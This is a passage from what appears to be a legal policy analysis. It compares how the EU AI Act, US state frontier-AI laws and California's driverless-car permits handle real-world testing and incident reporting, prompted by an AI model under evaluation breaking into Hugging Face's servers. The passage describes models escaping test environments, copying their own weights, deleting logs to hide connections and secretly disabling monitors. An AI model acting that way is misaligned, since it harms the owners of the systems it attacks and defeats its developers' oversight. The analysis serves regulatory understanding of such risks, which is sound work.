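The company then updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk.

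A break-in by a model under test would most naturally fall under the five-day limit. The Commission's guidelines interpret "serious incident" to include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", and mention cyberattacks. This wording could cover attacks on the model, attacks by the model, or both. If a court decided that it covered only attacks on the model, the developer would have to consider whether the break-in seriously harmed property or breached fundamental-rights obligations, in which case the limit would be 15 days.

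It is also unclear how serious a breach must be to require a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted this when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle this because, as Freshfields, another law firm, points out, it covers only the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.

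### Does the exemption for testing cover a live-network evaluation?

The reporting deadlines matter only if the Act applies to the test. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), Küsters concludes that it probably does not. He argues that Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, and that the evaluation was an internal test of an unreleased model. He also argues that the incident-reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. He finds no clear channel through which such an incident must be reported to the AI Office.

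Küsters does not discuss the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes real-world testing from the exemption. A live-network evaluation acts on real people's computers, so OpenAI might seem unable to rely on the exemption.

The definition of real-world testing in Article 3(57) makes this harder to argue. It covers the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data and to check that the system conforms to the Act. The requirement that it be a system rather than a model is the smallest obstacle, because a model with a browser and a command line is arguably already part of a system. The intended purpose is a larger obstacle, because Article 3(12) defines it as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A research prototype may have none of these, and few developers would list hacking other companies as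 an intended use.

Conformity is also a difficulty, because a capability test measures what a model can do, whereas the Act mostly uses "conformity" for the requirements on high-risk systems. A developer's opponent could reply that Article 55 requires evaluations, so a test that a company runs to satisfy it does check compliance with the Act. That argument stretches the definition, which refers to the conformity of the system, but it isn't hopeless.

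The argument for the exception relies more on the sentence's purpose. Laboratory testing can be free of the Act because its effects stay in the laboratory. That reason no longer holds once an agent can change files on a stranger's server, whatever the developer was trying to measure. An agent on the open internet also meets the definition's requirement about place, because it is outside any laboratory or simulation. If a developer could avoid the exception by declaring no intended purpose, the tests with the least predictable effects would get the most freedom.

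An EU court gives weight to a provision's purpose, but it would have trouble ignoring three elements of a definition that legislators wrote specifically for this term. The stronger argument is therefore that the exemption covers a contained evaluation that escapes by accident. The developer was testing a raw capability in what it believed was a simulated environment.

A deliberate test on the live internet is closer. Suppose a developer has built an agent to book travel and runs it on real airline websites for a month before launch to see how often it buys the wrong ticket. The agent is a system, it is doing its intended job, and it is outside the laboratory. The only doubt is whether the test is meant to assess conformity with the Act, and a developer that used the results to show compliance with any part of the Act would find it harder to argue that it was not.

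### Real-world testing with no approval route

If a court did treat the travel agent's trial as real-world testing, the developer could not apply for approval under Article 60, which is open only to high-risk systems. Booking flights is not on the list of high-risk uses. The other route is a regulatory sandbox, perhaps one run by the AI Office, but the Act does not guarantee the developer a place.

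The Act would then take the test out of the exemption and offer no way to approve it, but that does not seem to make the test unlawful. Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk systems and does not ban testing other kinds. The test would not automatically count as releasing the agent either. As with an unapproved hiring trial, that would depend on the ordinary definitions. A month of real bookings for paying customers might well count as putting the agent into service, but a prototype's attack on a server that the developer never meant it to find would not.

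A regulator gains little by establishing that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing. The Act can then apply to a test, but each duty still has its own trigger. Under the Act's text, the Article 55 duties begin when the model is placed on the market. A live-network evaluation of a never-released model could therefore fall outside the exemption and still carry no duty to report anything. Küsters' second point supports his conclusion even if his first one fails.

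### A prototype and a new version of a released model

Both of Küsters' points assume that the model was not on the market, but European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that at least one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe. It argues that OpenAI must secure the model and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before release, so it can't exempt OpenAI from Article 55's duties on a model it already sells. OpenAI might answer that the model, the tools and the test environment together formed a new, unreleased system. But Article 55's duties apply to the model, whatever system it runs in.

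Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of that model's life cycle, both before and after release. If a company sells a model in March and tests a retrained version in June, it is still testing the March model and still has duties under Article 55. If the June model comes from a fresh pre-training run, it is a different model.

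| What the developer is testing | Is the model on the market? | Article 55 under the Commission's approach |
|---|---|---|
| A released model with its safeguards off | Yes | Applies |
| A new version from the same pre-training run as a released model | Yes, as the same model | Applies |
| A model from a new pre-training run, planned for release | No | Risk assessment applies already; reporting is less certain |
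| A model from a new pre-training run, with no planned release | No | Probably does not apply |

The prototype in the Hugging Face case belongs in the second or fourth row, depending on how OpenAI trained it. If it belongs in the fourth, OpenAI could cite the exclusion of prototypes from the definition of a general-purpose model.

It might also invoke Article 2(6), the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, as excluding research aimed at better products. He suggests borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research partly by its "controlled conditions" and limits it to less than one tonne of a substance a year. He admits that the limit on scale transfers poorly to AI, since some pure science is done at enormous scale. The requirement of controlled conditions transfers better, and an evaluation that has reached other people's servers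 would probably not meet it.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason to consider it reportable is that it involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model need not have acted alone, because the guidelines include serious incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly". If OpenAI had run the same test with only a never-released prototype, the damage to Hugging Face could have been identical, with no clear duty to report it. A duty that depends on a model's training history protects server owners poorly, because they have no way of knowing that history.

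Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that the Act required OpenAI's report. A company unsure whether it must report has some reason to do so anyway. As act legal notes, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice.

### What the Commission has said

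The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in became public. Companies that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had a staff of 36. It also quoted Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

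In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, and that the office "has started enforcing these rules". *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

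The requests suggest that the Commission does not consider these incidents outside its powers, but they do not show which argument it accepts. Both companies sell models in Europe, and the AI Office can ask any provider that does so about its security without deciding whether Article 2(8) covers an unreleased prototype. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions in late November, and the Commission does not appear to have published a view on whether Article 2(8) applies by early December.

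Küsters wants the Commission to explain how companies should report serious incidents from pre-release evaluations, through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents in test flights as well as certified operations. New guidance could confirm that reporting starts at pre-training for models intended for the market. For prototypes that will never be released, a commitment in the code would bind only the companies that signed it, and a duty on everyone else would probably require amending the Act.

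## How California, New York and Illinois define deployment of a frontier model

In the EU, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model depend largely on whether the model is on the market. The American state laws on frontier models depend instead on when the developer "deploys" the model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose text it replaced in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard.

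California's SB 53, in Counsel Stack's copy, defines deploying as making a frontier model "available to a third party" who can then use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The replacement bill published by the New York State Senate has the same definition and exception. The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds research to the exception, which covers "researching, developing, or evaluating".

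A developer that sells access to its model has clearly deployed it, but giving a testing firm access to find out whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent is not deployment. If the firm keeps its access afterwards and uses the model to write invoices, the purpose is no longer mainly evaluation. The extra word in Illinois's definition also covers access for a university group that studies how a model works without evaluating it. It doesn't cover access for chemists who use the model to design catalysts, because they are researching chemistry, not the model.

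The laws don't specify whether "primary purpose" means the developer's purpose or the users', which gives developers some latitude. A developer could, for example, give 10,000 members of the public early access to a model and call it an evaluation, even if most of them used the model for homework.

### Why a break-in does not make a model available

If an agent breaks into a server, the server's owner can't give the model a task, modify it or copy it, so the model isn't available for the owner to use.

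"To make available" also describes something the developer does, so a developer that tried to keep its model off the internet has not made it available to anyone there. This second argument fails if the developer deliberately puts an agent on the open internet, but the first still holds. For example, an airline whose website takes a booking from a test agent has received the booking but not the model.

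It is less clear whether a developer has deployed a model that copies its own weights onto somebody else's machine. The machine's owner could then run, modify and copy the model, all of which are uses listed in the definition. But the laws cover the unauthorised removal of weights in their rules on safety incidents, and it would make little sense to require a developer to publish a release date and a list of supported languages because its model had copied itself.

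### Broader wording in two earlier bills

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed defined deployment much more broadly. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), deploying meant "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

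Under that wording, a developer would have deployed an unreleased model if its engineers used it to write ordinary company software. Before they started, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place. It could not have let them use the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways.

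The exemption for evaluation was wider than today's in one respect, because it included evaluating "other frontier models". Developers sometimes use one model to attack or grade another. If a developer now lends its model to an outside laboratory for that purpose, the current exception doesn't clearly apply, because the laboratory is evaluating a different model from the one it borrowed.

The first RAISE Act would therefore not have treated a live-network evaluation as deployment either, but it would have made an incident report much more likely. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. An incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. An agent that left an isolated test environment and attacked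 a stranger's server would arguably have fitted both descriptions. The developer's best remaining argument would have been that the episode didn't show an increased risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The replacement dropped "to use" from the definition and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

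California had also considered broader rules in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), did not define "deploy" and set duties in two stages. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model or using it for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer also had to take reasonable care that others could trace the model's actions back to the model, which would have helped the owner of a server under attack identify the source.

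The word "exclusively" would have extended the second set of duties to mixed activities, such as an evaluation that also did some of the company's routine work. "Reasonable" could have mattered more. If a developer had switched off the classifiers, given a model hacking tools and never checked whether the test machine had an internet connection, a court could have held that the evaluation was not reasonable, and that the developer therefore owed the second set of duties before starting it. Under the current definitions, whether an evaluation counts as deployment does not depend on how carefully it is run.

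After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn its recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Its analysis lists concessions to opponents, including dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Under another concession, developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of disclosing those assessments publicly.

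### Which duties wait for deployment

The main duty that begins at deployment is to publish a transparency report. A developer must do this before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller company's report contains basic product information: the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

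A "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model. If a live-network evaluation counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish this report, but little in it would help the owner of an attacked server.

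Several other duties apply whether or not the developer ever deploys the model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model of the required size. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the risk that a model in internal use will evade oversight. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these matters, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

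The developer must also comply with its own framework. If it has promised to run hacking tests only on machines without an internet connection and then runs one on a connected machine, it breaks the law even if it hasn't deployed the model. But the topics a framework must cover don't expressly include test environments, and if the developer has made no promises about them, this duty doesn't restrict which ones it uses.

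Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange a different schedule. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, in New York to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. The duty covers "any assessment" a developer makes, but none of the laws sets a minimum number of assessments.

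New York and Illinois impose one duty that expressly begins with development. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts, but includes no information about tests.

New York's Act applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If a model running in an Oregon data centre sent commands that took over a server in Manhattan, a New York court would have to decide whether the model was "operating" partly in New York. The server's owner would have a good argument that it was, since the attack took effect there, but the developer could answer that a model operates where its computations happen.

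The duty to report incidents can also arise before a model is deployed. Each state's reporting system must record whether an incident was linked to internal use of a model. Legislators would have had little reason to require this if the duty covered only events involving customers.

### Is an evaluation internal use?

None of the three laws defines "internal use". If the term includes evaluations, a large developer's framework has to address the catastrophic risks of running them, and the developer's regular summaries to the state have to cover any assessments of those risks. If the term excludes evaluations, a developer could leave its most dangerous tests out of both the framework and the summaries.

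The laws give some support to the narrower reading. Their definition of catastrophic risk refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Because this list separates development from use, a company could argue that evaluation is part of development. Frameworks must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, which suggests that evaluation comes before use.

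The broader reading is more convincing. In ordinary English, an engineer who gives a model a task and watches it work is using it, even if she only wants to see what it can do. Both earlier bills fit that meaning. The first RAISE Act defined deploying as using, then made an exception for evaluating, which it would have needed only if evaluating a model counted as using it. SB 1047 also referred to using a model for its evaluation. A court wouldn't be bound by wording that never took effect, but the wording shows how legislators in two of the three states understood the word "use".

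The purpose of the duty supports the same conclusion. The laws specifically mention the risk that a model in internal use will circumvent oversight. A model can do that as easily in a test as when it writes software for the company, and perhaps more easily, because testers often remove safeguards.

Even the broader reading leaves a gap when an outside laboratory evaluates the model on the laboratory's own computers. The developer has not deployed the model, because the access is mainly for evaluation, and the laboratory's work is hard to describe as the developer's internal use. The summaries that go to the state might therefore not cover an assessment of that test's risks.

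### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All three laws list the same critical safety incidents. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this heading until someone was injured or killed as a result.

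Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised is the second. The laws define such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that the developer's work on a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
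- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

If an unsupervised agent breaks into a company's servers and the clean-up costs $20 million, the developer has no duty to report the cyberattack under this heading, because the risk that the definition describes has not materialised. Destroyed data could count towards the $1 billion threshold, since property includes intangible property, but a fall in the victim's share price could not, because the laws exclude lost equity value.

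The third kind is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or bodily injury. It has no minimum number of victims, so one injured patient would be enough if a runaway agent disabled a hospital's equipment. The laws don't define "loss of control", but an agent that leaves its test environment against its developer's wishes seems to be a clear example. Most break-ins wouldn't qualify, because no one would be injured.

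These three categories cover disasters better than near misses. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some of the categories to events that result in harm. The first RAISE Act and SB 1047 would both have included some near misses. Regulators in other fields often learn about a danger from near misses, before anyone dies.

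### Deception outside a test designed to elicit it

The fourth kind of incident, which requires no harm, occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. Suppose a model in a capture-the-flag challenge reaches an outside server and then deletes the log entries that would have revealed the connection. The exception doesn't apply even though the model was being tested, because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not the concealment of hacking from the developer.

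In a different test, researchers might give a model a goal, let it discover that a monitoring program will interfere with that goal, and record whether it secretly disables the program. If it does, they don't have to report it, because the test was designed to elicit this behaviour. The exception is sensible, since a developer that had to notify the state after every positive result would have a reason to run fewer such tests. It also means that the state may not hear promptly about some very worrying results, though a large developer's risk assessments should take them into account.

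Some evaluations are harder to classify. A developer might run thousands of varied scenarios to find any kind of misconduct, and then argue that the search was designed to elicit deception too. That argument is plausible if some of the scenarios gave the model an opportunity to deceive its monitors, but weak otherwise.

A test of deception can also go further than its designers intended, as when a model that is supposed to fool a mock monitor fools the company's real one. The exception is probably best read as not covering this, even though the deception literally happened in the "context" of the evaluation. The exception is meant to avoid penalising developers for staged failures, and the real monitor's failure was not staged.

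The other elements of the definition exclude more events than the exception does. The model must deceive its own developer, so tricking a stranger into revealing a password is not enough. It must also use "deceptive techniques", which clearly include forging a log entry. But an agent that leaves a test environment through a software flaw may have defeated a control without deceiving anyone.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, but the laws give no baseline for measuring the increase. The developer judges this first, and it knows far more than the state about what happened. As a partial check, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, and California and Illinois protect certain employees who disclose serious dangers or violations. A server owner could file a report but would rarely know whether the model had deceived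 its developer.

### Deadlines, penalties and audits

The states differ more in how they enforce these duties than in how they define them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
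| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 1 January 2028, for large developers |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework duty from 1 January 2028 |

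When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, only California's law was in force.

New York's 72-hour deadline is ambiguous because it can run from either confirmation of an incident or reasonable belief that one occurred. A developer that learned on Monday that its model had probably caused an injury, and confirmed it three weeks later, could claim that the 72 hours ran from the confirmation. But that reading would make the words about reasonable belief almost pointless. Illinois avoids the problem by counting only from reasonable belief.

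In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not face these penalties if they fail to. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and neither law lets victims sue under it. Both laws leave other legal remedies intact, so the owner of a damaged server can still sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

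Only Illinois requires an annual audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and gets access to the unredacted documents it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any material departures from the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor could therefore discover that a developer had broken any promises in its framework about containing tests. The audit doesn't directly cover the separate section on incident reports, but the auditor can examine the framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents.

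### Federal proposals to override the state laws

No federal measure appears to have displaced any of the three laws by early December 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. That opposition does not by itself invalidate a state statute.

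Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override, or preempt, state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another such bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The Senate bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not published a text.

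A narrower federal law could coexist with the state laws. All three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a designated federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. For Illinois, the federal standard must also require comparable independent audits.

The Senate proposal might do little about testing. The reported power to block a model concerns its release, so it would not stop a developer from evaluating a prototype it never planned to release. The duty of care could matter more, but only if the final text applied it to models still under development.

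## How California moves driverless cars from testing to deployment

Unlike a developer evaluating a frontier model, a car company in California needs a state permit before it can let a prototype drive itself on a public street, even with an engineer at the wheel and no passengers on board. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits in sequence: for testing with a safety driver, for testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and for deployment.

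The DMV rewrote its rules for all three in April 2026. Some provisions took effect when the rules were adopted on 28 April, and others followed in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules also ended a ban on heavy self-driving vehicles that had kept autonomous trucks out of the scheme.

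The rules cover vehicles at level 3 or above on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over. A level 4 car doesn't need that person as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for, which engineers call its operational design domain. These conditions can include particular streets, speeds, hours and weather. A level 5 car has no such limits.

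### Who drives, who rides and who pays

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* classifies a trip on public roads as testing if the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees operate the car to assess, demonstrate and validate what its driving system can do. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. Any self-driving trip on a public road therefore needs either a testing permit or a deployment permit. The EU AI Act, by contrast, has no approval procedure for some real-world tests.

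Testing differs from deployment first in who operates the car. A designee is someone the manufacturer authorises to drive or operate it. A company could try to make its customers designees, but it would have to name each of them to the DMV, certify their training and driving records, and get a separate permit for each test driver. Someone who only summons a car and enters a destination is a passenger and doesn't count as operating it.

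Members of the public can ride in a test car without making the trip a deployment, but the company can't take payment for the ride from them or anyone else. If a hotel paid the company to collect its guests, the rides would break the testing rules even though the guests paid nothing.

The rules are less clear about freight. The December 2025 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* still showed wording that linked deployment to operation by the public, to sale or lease, and to carrying passengers or property for a fee. The adopted definition omits this wording. The testing rules ban paid passenger rides but don't appear to ban paid freight. A trucking company could argue that a trip carrying paid freight is still a test because it produces data the company needs.

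A company needs no permit to test driverless cars on a private track. But before a car goes onto public roads, which include public car parks, the company must test it under controlled conditions that resemble those it is intended to drive in as closely as practicable, and must reasonably conclude that it is safe to operate there.

### Testing with a safety driver

Suppose a start-up wants to run driverless taxis in San José and has ten cars ready. On 11 January 2027 it applies for its first testing permit and pays $3,600, which covers up to ten cars and 20 test drivers. It lists each car's registration details and software version, and submits an outline of its driver training course. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages for injuries, deaths or property damage, through insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance.

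Each test driver must have held a licence for three years with no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and must not have been convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten years. The DMV also requires the company to enrol its drivers in a programme that monitors their records.

The start-up must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The description covers the following areas:

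- whether the system stays safe when a part fails, and when every part works as designed
- risks specific to AI
- cybersecurity
- day-to-day operations, including maintenance and what the company does after a crash

If the start-up leaves out a required element, it has to justify the omission. Some elements, such as remote operations and preventing misuse by passengers, apply only once the start-up removes the driver.

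Companies give the DMV a description of their evidence rather than all of it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be large and highly technical, and that no single safety standard exists for these systems. Companies must instead say which standards and methods they used. The DMV can consult outside experts. It dropped a proposal to require a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, so a safety case can go out of date between applications. The DMV can, however, request a current description when it investigates an incident.

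By 26 January, ten business days after the application, the DMV must tell the start-up whether it has received all the documents. The rules set no deadline for reviewing what the documents say. A permit issued on 15 March lasts until the end of March 2029. Once the start-up has the permit, its cars can drive themselves on public roads, with a test driver in the driver's seat who watches the road and can take over immediately.

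Testing starts on 29 March. If each car covers 50 miles a day in autonomous mode, five days a week, the ten cars together cover 2,500 miles a week. They reach the 50,000-mile minimum for the next permit after 20 weeks, on 13 August 2027.

Throughout those weeks, the start-up sends the DMV a monthly report of the miles each car drove in autonomous mode and every time a test driver took over because the system had failed. The report for April is due on 17 May, the first business day on or after the 15th. A separate monthly report lists hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The company reports an event if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour. It must file a report even when it has nothing to list.

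After a crash, the start-up sends the DMV the same full report that it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, within the same time limits. If that agency withdrew its reporting order, California would still apply the June 2025 version. Each car must also store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision, and the company must keep the data for three years.

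Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent because the car seemed dangerous.

The DMV can suspend or revoke a testing permit if the company breaks the rules, loses its insurance, ignores a request for information or runs its cars in a way that poses an unreasonable risk. It normally gives 15 days' notice but must act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also impose milder restrictions, such as reducing the number of cars, the area or the hours of testing, or requiring a test driver in driverless cars. After a suspension, the company must stop all testing on public roads until it has explained how it fixed the problem.

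### Testing with nobody in the driver's seat

On 1 September 2027 the start-up applies for a driverless testing permit. It must also keep its first permit valid, because it would lose the second if it lost the first. It reports its mileage and the past year's system failures, crashes and hard braking, certifies that its cars meet level 4 or 5, and states where and when they can drive. The cars must also comply with federal vehicle standards or have an exemption.

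The 50,000 miles must come from roads throughout the operational design domain, so a company can't qualify for a whole city by testing in one small part of it. Low-speed vehicles, with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour, need only 10,000 miles. Heavy vehicles need 500,000, of which up to 400,000 can come from outside California.

San José has to receive written notice that lists every public road the cars will use, the start date, the days and hours of testing, and the number and type of vehicles. Testing doesn't require the city's consent.

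The start-up now needs people to help the cars remotely, and the rules treat two kinds of helper differently. A remote driver can steer and brake in real time, and so needs an individual permit and a driving record as clean as a test driver's. A remote assistant guides a car that is having difficulty, for example by giving it a new task, but leaves the driving to the system. Assistants need training and an ordinary driving licence. The California DMV says it had proposed permits for assistants too, but dropped the idea because they don't drive and may change jobs often.

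The company describes how it decides how many staff must be available and how it trains them. California sets no fixed ratio of staff to cars. The company must also monitor each car continuously over a communications network with a backup, and explain what happens if the link fails.

Firefighters and police have no driver to talk to, so the company writes a plan for them. It explains how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to disconnect the power, where to cut the bodywork to free a passenger and how to move the car off the road. The company must also offer regular training and review the plan every year. For light vehicles like the start-up's, someone who knows the car's situation must answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close off an area electronically, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

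Suppose the DMV approves the permit on 1 December 2027. Local emergency services must have the web address of the plan at least ten business days before testing begins, so the start-up gives it to them by mid-December. It sends out its first empty car on 3 January 2028. Each of the ten cars now covers 100 miles a day, five days a week, so the fleet reaches another 50,000 miles after ten weeks, on 10 March.

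When a car has no test driver to take over, the company files a monthly report of immobilisations instead of system failures. A car is immobilised when it stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue by itself, and needs somebody to retrieve or drive it. If one of the start-up's cars stopped on a railway crossing on 9 February and stayed there for 14 minutes, the start-up would give the time, place and length of the stop in the report due on 15 March. It would also have to report that the car was on the tracks, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and how it got moving again.

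News of an incident such as a car on a railway line could take five weeks to reach the DMV through the monthly report. The DMV can demand information sooner if there is a credible account from another agency or a member of the public, including one posted online. It can also shorten the deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard.

The driverless permit also lasts two years. The DMV can suspend it for the same reasons as the first permit, or if the cars operate outside the conditions in the application.

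### Deployment

The start-up applies to deploy on 3 April 2028. The DMV requires 50,000 miles under the testing permit that matches the product, so a driverless taxi must have covered them with nobody in the driver's seat. The start-up has driven 100,000 miles in total, including those with safety drivers. A level 3 car still needs a driver, so a company that wants to sell one can apply after 50,000 miles with test drivers and skip driverless testing.

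Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles of testing in each phase, or a million altogether. The rule on out-of-state testing is clumsily worded, but it seems to require at least 100,000 miles in California in each phase. Ten trucks each driving 400 miles a day, five days a week, would take 25 weeks to complete one phase. The rules also bar driverless trucks from most local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuelling stations.

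The start-up's application includes an up-to-date description of the safety case, the results from its test miles and new certifications. The start-up certifies that the cars can't operate in autonomous mode outside their operational design domain, that they meet current industry cybersecurity standards, and that it is satisfied they are safe. In addition to its cover for testing, it must show that it could pay for damage its deployed cars cause. A company that sells cars to private owners must also submit a plan for teaching them what the system can and can't do, and must stop a car from driving itself until it has the latest safety updates.

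The DMV has 30 business days, until 15 May, to say whether the application is incomplete. Once the application is complete, the DMV has another 30 business days to ask for corrections. It can't approve a driverless service until 30 days after notifying the public. The application expires if the start-up doesn't get approval within a year of applying. The DMV must approve a complete application if the testing convinces it that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Suppose it approves this one on 1 September 2028, nearly 20 months after the start-up first applied to test.

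| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment of a driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
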